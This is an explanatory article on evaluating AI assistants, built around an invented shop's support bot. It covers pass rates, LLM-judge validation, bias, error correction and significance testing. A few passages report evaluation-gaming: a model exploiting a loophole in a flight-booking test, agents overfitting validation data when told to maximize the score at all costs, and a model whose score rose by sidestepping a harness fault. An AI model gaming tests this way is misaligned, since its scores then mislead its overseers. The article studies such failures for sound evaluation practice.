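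Grading the result can still produce unfair failures, because a designer may not have thought of every good result. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a flight-booking test that Anthropic described in January 2026, and the grader marked its valid solution as a failure because it wasn't the expected one.

Whether using the loophole was acceptable depends on what the company wants from its assistant, so no grader could have settled it. The shop's team should read the traces of failed cases before trusting a score. If the team finds a solution nobody anticipated, the returns specialist should decide whether it passes and add the decision to the case.

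### Success once and success every time

Since an assistant can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next, teams run each case several times. They can summarize the runs in two ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

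Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, the chance that it succeeds every time (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that it succeeds at least once (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Over ten attempts, pass^10 is under 6% and pass@10 is almost 100%. A team that reports only pass@k can therefore make an unreliable product look nearly perfect.

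Pass@k is appropriate when somebody can discard the bad attempts. If the assistant drafts three replies and a human agent sends the best one, pass@3 describes the product well. When the assistant deals with customers directly, pass^k is more relevant, because a customer who is wrongly told that a refund is impossible may not ask again, and a mistaken cancellation may be hard to undo.

The formulas apply to a single case. A team that puts the average success rate of a whole set into them can get the wrong answer, as these two invented sets show:

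| | Every case passes 75% of the time | 75 of 100 cases always pass and 25 never do |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 75% | 75% |
| Pass@3 | 98% | 75% |
| Pass^3 | 42% | 75% |

The two assistants need different fixes. The assistant in the middle column can handle every case, but not reliably, so the team might simplify the prompt or add a check before each action. The assistant in the right column lacks something specific, such as a policy document or a tool. The team should calculate both measures for each case, then average each measure across cases.

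### Whether a score measures what its name suggests

A team can calculate a metric correctly and still misunderstand what it measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test qualities they couldn't observe directly, such as personality.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness." Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81% relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty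 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These were research benchmarks, so the percentages don't describe product evals. The reviewers' judgments were also imperfect, with only moderate agreement on the 46 articles that two people reviewed. But product teams can easily make the same mistakes. Van der Maden and colleagues describe an earlier study in which practitioners confused their goals for quality with a metric they knew how to calculate. When asked about their goals, they talked about perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text.

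Van der Maden and colleagues separate the construct (what the team cares about) from the measurement (how the team observes it) and the criterion (how good is good enough). Suppose the shop wants the assistant to solve customers' problems. The shop measures this by the share of support tickets that are closed, and sets a criterion of 75%. The assistant closes 80 tickets out of 100, so it passes. The specialist then reads the 80 conversations and finds that in 20 of them the customer gave up and the ticket closed automatically, so the assistant solved only 60 problems. If a new prompt made it harder to reach a human, more customers would give up and the score might improve.

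Bean and colleagues recommend defining the quality being measured precisely, listing what the definition leaves out, and checking that other skills don't affect the score. For example, if a test of refund decisions requires the answer in a strict data format, an assistant that makes the right decision but misplaces a bracket will fail. The team can check for this problem by grading the decision and the format separately.

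The shop can also test a metric by changing one thing in the replies and checking whether the score changes as it should. The specialist takes twenty good replies, makes each one longer without adding any information, and grades them again for helpfulness. If the scores go up, the metric is partly measuring length. The specialist then puts a wrong returns window into each original reply, which should lower the scores. The shop can check the automatic count of closed tickets against the specialist's reading of fifty conversations and, after launch, against how many customers write in again about the same order. If the results often disagree, the shop should change the measurement, or at least label it "tickets closed" instead of "problems solved."

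## Checking an automated judge against human labels

The invented shop builds an LLM judge to detect missed handoffs, since code can't determine whether a customer needed a human. Like any classifier, the judge needs testing, so the team compares its labels with a person's and counts the false positives and false negatives.

### Building the handoff judge

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar say the most common mistake is asking one judge to catch too many kinds of error. They recommend a separate judge for each failure, because a single overall verdict can hide problems. In an example from Husain's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, an assistant cancels a flight without asking for confirmation, and the conversation passes because the customer got what they asked for. A judge that checked only for confirmation would have failed the conversation.

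An expert then labels 100 to 200 conversations for that one failure. Husain and Shankar suggest setting aside 10–20% as possible examples for the judge's prompt, 40–45% as a development set and the rest as a test set. They suggest that the development and test sets each contain 30 to 50 passes and as many failures. The shop's specialist labels 240 conversations, half of which contain a missed handoff. Forty are set aside as possible examples for the prompt, and the development and test sets get 100 each.

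The specialist also writes a short explanation of each label. Husain advises making it detailed enough for a new employee to understand, because the judge will learn from it too. Husain helped build a judge for Honeycomb's Query Assistant, which turns plain-English requests into queries. The judge's prompt contained a description of the query language, guidelines, and sample queries with an expert's critique and verdict.

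The judge should receive only the parts of the trace it needs, since extra material can make it less accurate. To judge handoffs, it needs the messages, the record of any transfer and the policy rule, but probably not the product pages the assistant looked up. The team can test which parts matter by removing one at a time and checking whether the judge's agreement with the human labels changes.

Next, the team runs the judge on the development set and reads the cases where it disagrees with the specialist. Some disagreements are due to missing context. For example, if the text the judge received didn't include the transfer record, it may flag a customer who was transferred. Others come from a vague definition, such as a prompt that doesn't say whether "is there anyone i can actually talk to" counts as asking for a human. Sometimes the specialist's label is wrong. It's easiest to do this work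 with a strong model, then try cheaper ones and measure how much accuracy they lose.

When the team has finished making changes, it runs the judge once on the test set:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed handoff | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No missed handoff | 4 | 46 | 50 |

The judge's TPR is 0.90 (45/50) and its TNR is 0.92 (46/50). If these rates were much lower than on the development set, the team would suspect that it had overfitted the prompt. It could revise the judge, but it would then need a new test set.

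### What accuracy hides

This judge is right about 91 of the 100 test conversations. Accuracy is a fair summary here because half of the conversations are failures, but it is misleading when failures are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges at Meta that looked for violations in 1,000 outputs, 83 of which contained one. The last column below shows how a judge that flags nothing would have done.

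| | Judge A | Judge B | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught (of 83) | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| False alarms (of 917) | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% | 50% |

The useless judge has the highest accuracy but the lowest balanced accuracy, which is the average of TPR and TNR. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy because an imperfect judge shrinks the differences between versions of a product. The measured difference in the violation rate is the true difference multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, known as Youden's J. A true gap of 10 percentage points will therefore show up as about 6 points with judge A and 5 with judge B.

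In 100,000 simulated scenarios, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. Balanced accuracy is a sensible default, but it overstates the difference between judges A and B. Judge A's results are noisier, so the two would need about the same number of outputs to detect a given difference. A team that has to read every flagged output might prefer B, because A's 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms.

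Percentage agreement can also overstate how well a judge matches people. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two replies. The judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the agreement figures left out pairs that people had called a tie. If two possible answers were equally common, correcting 85% agreement for chance would give a kappa of 0.70.

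The judges' ranking also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. The shop therefore has to test candidate judges on its own labels rather than choose one from a leaderboard.

### From flags to a failure rate

The team runs the judge on 1,000 random live conversations, and it flags 190. The failure rate isn't 19%, because some flags are false alarms and the judge misses some failures. If f is the true failure rate, then:

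share flagged = TPR × f + (1 − TNR) × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives:

f = (share flagged + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

f = (0.19 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.82 ≈ 13.4%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and statisticians have long used it for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval. In the paper's simulations, an ordinary interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

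If the team knew the judge's TPR and TNR exactly, the 95% interval would run from about 10% to 16%. But it estimated each rate from only 50 conversations, and that uncertainty has to be included:

standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/n + f² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − f)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Here p is the share flagged (0.19), n is the number of live conversations (1,000), m₁ is the number of labelled failures (50), and m₀ is the number of labelled good conversations (also 50). The standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 5% to 22%. A version of the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples runs from about 2% to 21%.

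About 86% of the variance comes from the TNR. Most live conversations are good, so a small error in the false alarm rate affects hundreds of them. The shop should label nearly four good conversations for every failure, according to Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels. If it labelled 150 more good conversations and the TNR stayed the same, the interval would narrow to about 8% to 19%.

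The specialist could also ignore the judge and label 100 random live conversations. If 13.4% is the true rate, the interval would typically be about 7% to 20%, narrower than the judge's original one. Lee and colleagues work out when each approach is more precise. With unlimited live conversations, a judge that is right 91% of the time on both good and bad outputs gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone only if the failure rate is between about 14% and 86%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough to beat human labels, but one judge was on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

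A team can also combine the two approaches with prediction-powered inference. A person labels a random sample of live conversations, and the team uses the judge's average error on that sample to correct the judge's overall score. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 100 randomly chosen conversations and the specialist finds 14 failures in the same 100. The judge is 6 points too high, so the team lowers the judge's overall score from 19% to 13%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. But prediction-powered inference requires labels from a random sample of the traffic, so the shop can't use its half-and-half test set.

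The team also needs to know how many of the flagged conversations are real failures. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 conversations at the estimated failure rate and at a much lower one.

| | Failure rate 13.4% | Failure rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 134 | 20 |
| Real failures flagged | 121 | 18 |
| False alarms | 69 | 78 |
| Share of flags that are real | 64% | 19% |

The judge is equally good in both columns. But if the shop fixes most of its missed handoffs, four out of five flags will be false alarms, and the uncorrected score of nearly 10% will be almost five times the true rate.

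### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction assumes that the judge has the same TPR and TNR on live traffic as on the labelled conversations. The share of failures can differ, but live failures must be about as hard to spot as the labelled ones, and good live conversations about as easy to recognize.

The way the team finds its examples can break this assumption. At a failure rate of 13.4%, the specialist would have to read about 900 random conversations to find 120 missed handoffs, so the team will probably search for them with keywords or a model. Such searches find customers who write "I want a human" more easily than those who only hint. A judge tested mostly on obvious cases will seem better than it is. If its TPR on live traffic were only 0.70, the same 190 flags would mean a failure rate of about 18%.

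The rates can also change when the product changes. Suppose a new version of the assistant lowers the failure rate to 10% but words its replies differently, and the judge's TNR falls to 0.86. The judge now flags 21.6% of conversations. Using the old TNR, the team would calculate a failure rate of 16.6% and wrongly conclude that the new version is worse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error like this in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave an interval too wide to be useful. A method based on prediction-powered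 inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model being compared and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. The shop's specialist should therefore label some conversations from the new version before the team compares its score with the old version's.

The judge can also change while the product stays the same. If an update to the judge's model raises its false alarm rate from 8% to 12%, the share of flagged conversations rises from 19% to about 22.5%, and the shop's managers will think the assistant has got worse. Newer models aren't always better judges. In Norman and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with people less than the older GPT-4.1-mini did on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and about as much on a third benchmark.

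The team should pin the judge's model, as it does the assistant's. Fiedler notes that LangChain and Microsoft both advise rerunning a judge on the same human-labelled data whenever the judge changes. If the new TPR and TNR differ from the old ones, the team should also rescore the previous version of the product, so that the same judge has scored both versions.

### Position, length and self-preference

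Some judges respond to features of a reply that are unrelated to its quality. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, trace research on these biases back to the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues described judges that favoured replies in certain positions, longer replies and replies they had written themselves.

Position bias is now small in many strong judges, though not all. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of replies in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one position 50.2% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 62.5% and Qwen 3 8B 69%. Flash and Qwen gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers ran them again, so a consistent judge can still be biased.

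The size of the bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a mild position bias on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which had models compare summaries, Haiku's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of these, and the first both times in one. The shop's handoff judge can't have this problem, because it reads one conversation at a time.

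Length bias seems to have shrunk more. In all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues studied, the correlation between a reply's extra length and winning was about 0.01 or less. That was an average over ordinary pairs judged with one set of instructions, so a judge could still reward padding in particular cases. The shop can test for this by padding some labelled replies and checking whether the verdicts change.

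Whether judges favour their own work is more disputed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied pass/fail criteria, which are close to what a product judge uses. It measured how often 12 judges marked failed criteria as passed in their own outputs and in those of unrelated models. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this error on its own outputs as on those of unrelated models. On medical conversations, the ratios ranged from 0.71 to 1.54, so some judges were stricter with their own outputs. A majority vote among several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

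GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it was also the most accurate judge on the coding benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Some of its leniency may come from the difficulty of the tasks, because a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be subtle and it might miss them in any model's work. But Pombal and colleagues say the bias remains when they control for difficulty.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether question difficulty explains self-preference by repeating earlier experiments in which judges chose between two answers. When a judge had answered a question badly, they replaced its answer with another model's equally bad one. The judges favoured these answers almost as often as their own, which accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference. The judges were mostly older models, and some still showed a smaller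 bias.

Telling an automated judge who wrote something affects its scores more clearly than actual authorship does. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose story elements from a fixed list, then scored their own and one another's choices. Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own choices after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges whose ratings fell mostly on two adjacent scores. With labels, judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it their own than when the prompt attributed it to another model, regardless of which model had made it.

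The shop should therefore leave the name of the assistant's model out of the judge's prompt. Husain and Shankar think using the same model for the product and the judge is usually fine if the judge agrees well with human labels. That is reasonable for tracking one product, but it's riskier when the team compares two assistants and only one runs on the judge's model.

### When experts disagree

TPR and TNR are calculated as if the expert's labels were correct. In the shop's earlier comparison of two labellers, the specialist marked 38 of 100 conversations as failures, and a colleague marked 30 of those. If the colleague were a judge, their TPR would be 79% and their TNR 90% (56 of 62). The handoff judge agrees with the specialist more closely, but the colleague had the harder task of looking for every kind of failure. High agreement with the specialist may only mean that the judge has learned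 one person's standard.

Wrong labels also affect the rates. If the specialist rechecks the five failures the judge missed and decides that three weren't failures, the TPR rises from 45/50 to 45/47, or 96%. But rechecking only the disagreements favours the judge, because labels that both the judge and the specialist got wrong stay in place. The specialist should also recheck some of the agreements, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

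A second expert should label part of the test set independently. If the two experts often disagree about whether hints such as "this is getting nowhere" count as requests for a human, changing the judge's prompt won't help until the shop decides. If the disagreement is reasonable and the shop doesn't need a fixed rule, the judge could return "unsure" and leave the decision to a person.

### Automatic tuning and smaller classifiers

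Software can help improve a judge's prompt. The GEPA algorithm, for example, tries changes to the prompt and checks whether the verdicts agree better with human labels. Husain and Shankar recommend reading some disagreements first, because rewording the prompt can't supply a missing transfer record or correct a bad label. They don't report how much GEPA improves a typical judge.

Automatic tuning makes overfitting easier because it can involve hundreds or thousands of trials. If it tries 200 prompts that would each be right 90% of the time in the long run, the best one could score about 97% on a development set of 100 examples by luck alone. The team therefore needs a test set that the algorithm never uses. If the development set contains few failures, the team should also tune for balanced accuracy, or the algorithm may choose a prompt that passes nearly everything.

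The judge can also be a classifier that doesn't write text, instead of a language model. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, including TypeSafe's Jev, which take a question with fixed options and return a probability for each option. They cost about 37 times less than LLM judges from 2026 and gave more consistent verdicts, but they were also more biased. All eight changed some verdicts when two replies swapped places, which the 2026 LLM judges rarely did.

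The researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they sent the same prompt twice, so that they didn't mistake randomness for bias. Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the researchers rewrote the better of two replies to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Both replies in these pairs were correct, and the better one was only clearer. An angry tone might be a good reason to prefer the other reply, especially in customer support, so the fall isn't purely an error.

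The decision model had given probabilities near 50% for most of the verdicts that changed, so the shop could send such conversations to the specialist. It could also lower the probability threshold for flagging a conversation, which would catch more failures but cause more false alarms. It would have to choose that threshold on the development set and then measure TPR and TNR on the test set, as for any other judge.

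### When to do without a judge

Labelling conversations for the handoff judge takes about four hours at a minute each, and the team also needs time to find the examples, study disagreements and keep the judge up to date. Husain and Shankar advise building a judge only for problems the team will work on repeatedly. At the shop, that rules out judges for poor tone, which a clearer prompt should mostly fix, and for double refunds, which code can detect.

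If the shop needs the rate of missed handoffs only once or twice a year, the specialist can read 100 random conversations and estimate it at least as precisely as the judge can. A judge is more useful when the team is trying a new prompt every few days or needs to find the failures among 2,000 conversations a day. Even then, the team should give up on a judge whose J is still low after several rounds of work. With a TPR of 0.60 and a TNR of 0.70, for example, J is only 0.30, and the correction more than triples any error in the share flagged.

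Rare failures are the hardest to measure. If the handoff judge flagged 7% of conversations, the formula would give a failure rate of −1.2%, because 7% is less than the false alarm rate measured on the test set. The team would know only that the true rate was probably low. But the judge could still help the team find examples of failures. If the failure rate were 2%, 19% of flagged conversations would be real failures, so the specialist would find failures about nine times as often by reading flagged conversations as by reading conversations at random.

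## Deciding whether a new version is better

The invented shop's evaluation set has grown to 200 cases. The current version of the assistant passes 160 of them (80%), and a version with a rewritten prompt passes 170 (85%). The team doesn't know yet whether the new prompt is better or the difference is due to chance.

### Where the noise comes from

A score can change even if the product's quality doesn't. Another 200 cases might have been easier, a source of variation that Wang (2025) calls data noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The assistant could also have answered the same cases differently on another run, which Wang calls prediction noise. The grader could have marked the same answers differently, and an LLM judge may make more mistakes on one version's replies than on the other's.

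Prediction noise can be large for agents because they take many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences grew into different strategies. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model scored anywhere from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, even though the software started in the same state each time.

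### The standard error of a pass rate

If a version passes a share p of n independent cases, the standard error of its pass rate is:

standard error = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

The standard error is 2.8 percentage points for the old version and 2.5 for the new one. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the old version's interval is about 74% to 86%. With one run per case, the formula accounts for both data noise and prediction noise. It doesn't correct for a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

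If the team treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.5²), or 3.8 points. The 95% interval for the 5-point gain then runs from about −2 to +12, so the new prompt could be slightly worse.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing standard errors like these with every score. They rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. This approximation is poor for small test sets. If the assistant passes all 20 of 20 cases, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the result has no uncertainty. If it passes 19, the 95% confidence interval runs from 85% to 105%, even though a score can't exceed 100%.

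Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evals of different sizes. With 100 cases, intervals that should have contained the true pass rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 19 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%, and for 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. On the shop's 200 cases, the two methods differ by less than a point. The choice of method matters more when the team looks at a small subset, such as the 20 customers who need a human.

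### Comparing the versions case by case

Both versions ran on the same 200 cases, so the team can get a more precise answer by pairing the results:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 156 | 4 | 160 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The new prompt changed the result on only 18 cases, fixing 14 and breaking 4. If the two versions were equally good, each of those cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. Eighteen tosses give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 about 3% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which works on small sets because it doesn't assume a bell curve.

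The standard error of the gain is √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n, where b is the number of fixed cases and c is the number of broken ones. The same net gain can be much less certain if more cases change:

| | 14 fixed, 4 broken | 30 fixed, 20 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain | 5 points | 5 points |
| Standard error | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 95% interval | 1 to 9 points | −2 to 12 points |
| Exact McNemar p | 0.03 | 0.20 |

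If a new version fixes 30 cases and breaks 20, the team can't distinguish the net gain of 10 from noise. The total score doesn't show how many cases were fixed and how many were broken, so the team should store the result for every case.

Wang offers a rule of thumb for published results that omit these details. The standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, which would be 2.8 points here. Wang derived the rule from tests with right and wrong answers, so it may not hold for grades of qualities such as tone.

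A team can also work out in advance how many cases it needs. To detect a true gain 80% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold for significance:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of cases that change − gain²) / gain²

If 9% of cases change, as with the 18 above, the shop needs about 275 cases to detect a 5-point gain and about 1,760 to detect a 2-point gain. If 25% change, it needs nearly 780 for the 5-point gain.

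*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies this standard to public leaderboards. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to detect reliably. The shop's test would also fall short of the standard, because it has 200 cases and needs 275. The p-value of 0.03 still stands, but a repeat of the test could easily miss a real gain of this size. Kotawala also warns that a common shortcut for adapting sample-size calculators to paired tests gives about half the required sample size, 515 instead of 1,028 in one example.

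The p-value isn't enough to decide whether to release the new prompt, either. If one of the four broken cases is a double refund, the team shouldn't release the prompt, no matter how many conversations have improved.

### Related cases and repeated runs

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the shop had made its 200 cases by rewording 50 customer messages four ways each. If the assistant always handled the four versions of a message the same way, the set would contain only 50 independent cases, and the standard error of the old pass rate would be 5.7 points instead of 2.8.

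The evidence that the new version is better would also be weaker. If the 14 fixed cases came from only five messages and the 4 broken ones from two others, the comparison would rest on five improved messages and two worsened ones, and the p-value would rise from 0.03 to 0.45.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related cases by adding up how much the scores within each group vary together. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction is also unreliable on small sets of cases, and prefer a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

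Repeated runs of one case are related in the same way, so running its 200 cases five times doesn't give the shop 1,000 independent results. The team should average the five results for each case, then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

Repeating runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise, so extra runs help less and less. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly across cases from 0 to 100%, two runs per case cut the variance of a score by a third compared with one run, four runs cut it by half, and unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds.

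Repeated runs are often more useful for comparing two versions than for scoring one, because pairing already removes much of the data noise. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, a difference must be about 12 points to be significant if the results are unpaired and each version is run once. Either pairing the results or averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

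Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to make its answers more consistent. A true/false question that the model gets right 60% of the time at normal temperature becomes one it always gets right, and a question it gets right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. This removes noise that the team could have averaged away, but adds differences between cases that it can't average away. The team is also testing settings that customers won't get. Some randomness may remain even at temperature zero, where the scores in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* still varied.

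### A more stable judge at Airbnb

Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* describes how grader noise affected work at Airbnb. Teams were trying to measure improvements of around 1% to 3%, but the same judge's scores drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data. Models also wrote the reference answers, and about three quarters of those changed when the team generated them again. A 2% rise could therefore come from the product, the judge or the references.

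Airbnb's solution was to store the reference answers and the judge's scores. If a new version produces an output that the judge has already scored for that case, the system reuses the score. More than half of the outputs from different versions were identical, so this saved a lot of work and kept unchanged outputs from adding noise to a comparison. Storing results also lets a job that stops at example 8,000 resume there.

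Storing a score makes it repeatable but no more accurate. If the judge was wrong the first time, the mistake stays in every later comparison. Saberidokht objects to majority votes among repeated judgments because they converge on the judge's usual opinion, which may be wrong. A stored score has the same weakness. The shop would also save less than Airbnb did, because its assistant rarely words a long reply the same way twice.

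Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations, instead averages the scores of three judges whose prompts are worded differently but mean the same thing. It reports that this cut the variance of its scores by at least half. Three fully independent judges would cut it by two thirds. A team could combine the two methods by storing the average of three judgments. Saberidokht adds the check of repeating the comparison with a different judge. If the gain then disappears, the new version isn't worth releasing, even if the gain passed a significance test.

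### Choosing among many prompts

Suppose the shop had tested twenty new prompts instead of one, and none was truly better or worse than the old prompt. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one new prompt looked significantly better.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With twenty prompts, the p-value has to be below 0.0025, so a result of 0.03 would no longer be statistically significant. The correction is strict, and it works only if the team counts every prompt it tried, including those it abandoned after a quick look.

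The winning prompt's score will also be too high, as it was with the twenty spam filters. If the prompts all had a true pass rate of 80% and independent errors, the best would score about 85% on 200 cases. In practice, similar prompts tend to fail the same cases, so their scores differ less by chance. If any two prompts disagree on only 9% of cases, the best will score about 83%.

### How fast a development set wears out

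A team that keeps rewriting a prompt after seeing its score makes many more comparisons than it counts. In theory, the prompt can substantially overfit the test set within relatively few tries, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) explains.

In practice, machine learning researchers have found less damage from reusing test sets than they feared. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that had been heavily used for years. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), scores were generally lower on the new sets, but the models that had done best on the old sets still did best. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes similar evidence from Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, where rankings on public test data closely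 matched rankings on hidden data.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to compare choosing the best of 30 settings on validation data with choosing it on the test data, which the usual rule forbids. Choosing on the test data inflated scores on every benchmark, but usually by less than the scores varied from run to run. On the image benchmarks, it gave no advantage in over 40% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. The ranking of models barely changed when settings for all of them were chosen on the test data.

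Averages like these can hide bad cases. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from repeated tuning in about 60% of searches, but serious harm in about 10%.

This research offers the shop only limited reassurance, because most of it used much larger test sets. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine learning test sets usually have at least ten thousand examples. If twenty independent versions all had a true pass rate of 80%, the luckiest would score about 0.7 points above that rate on 10,000 cases, compared with 5 points on 200. In Fregonara and colleagues' main results, the inflation was largest relative to the noise on MRPC, a text dataset with only about 4,000 examples in total.

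Prompt writers also see more than scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents improve models on eight tasks, using validation sets of 5,000 examples or more. The agents normally saw only a score, and they overfitted little. Other agents could see the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation results were more than 10% better than their results on fresh data. An engineer who reads each failed case and adds a sentence to the prompt to fix it has similar access to the data, but usually isn't trying to maximize the score at all costs.

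Bertran and colleagues also tried telling the agents only whether each attempt beat the best so far. The agents did as well as those that saw full scores, and the restriction made it possible to prove a limit on overfitting. After 50 attempts and seven improvements, a score on 5,000 examples should be within 4.7 points of the true score. The same formula gives about 23 points for 200 cases. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual error would probably be much smaller, but the guarantee is too weak for a team with 200 cases to rely on.

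Testing on fresh cases is a better safeguard. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into a development set after use. The shop could set aside 100 recent conversations, use them to test only release candidates, and move them to the development set once the team has read the failures.

### Reading the transcripts before believing the score

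Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on a talk by Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra, describes how Buleandra tested a newer model on an eval for an AI data analyst. The model beat its predecessor by nine points. Before reporting the gain to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra read the transcripts and saw that the newer model tended to add a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which caps the number of rows returned. That is often sensible, but here it happened to avoid a fault in the test harness, the software that runs the eval. When Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

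The newer model consistently avoided the fault, so the difference was real, but better analysis didn't cause it. More cases or repeated runs wouldn't have revealed this.

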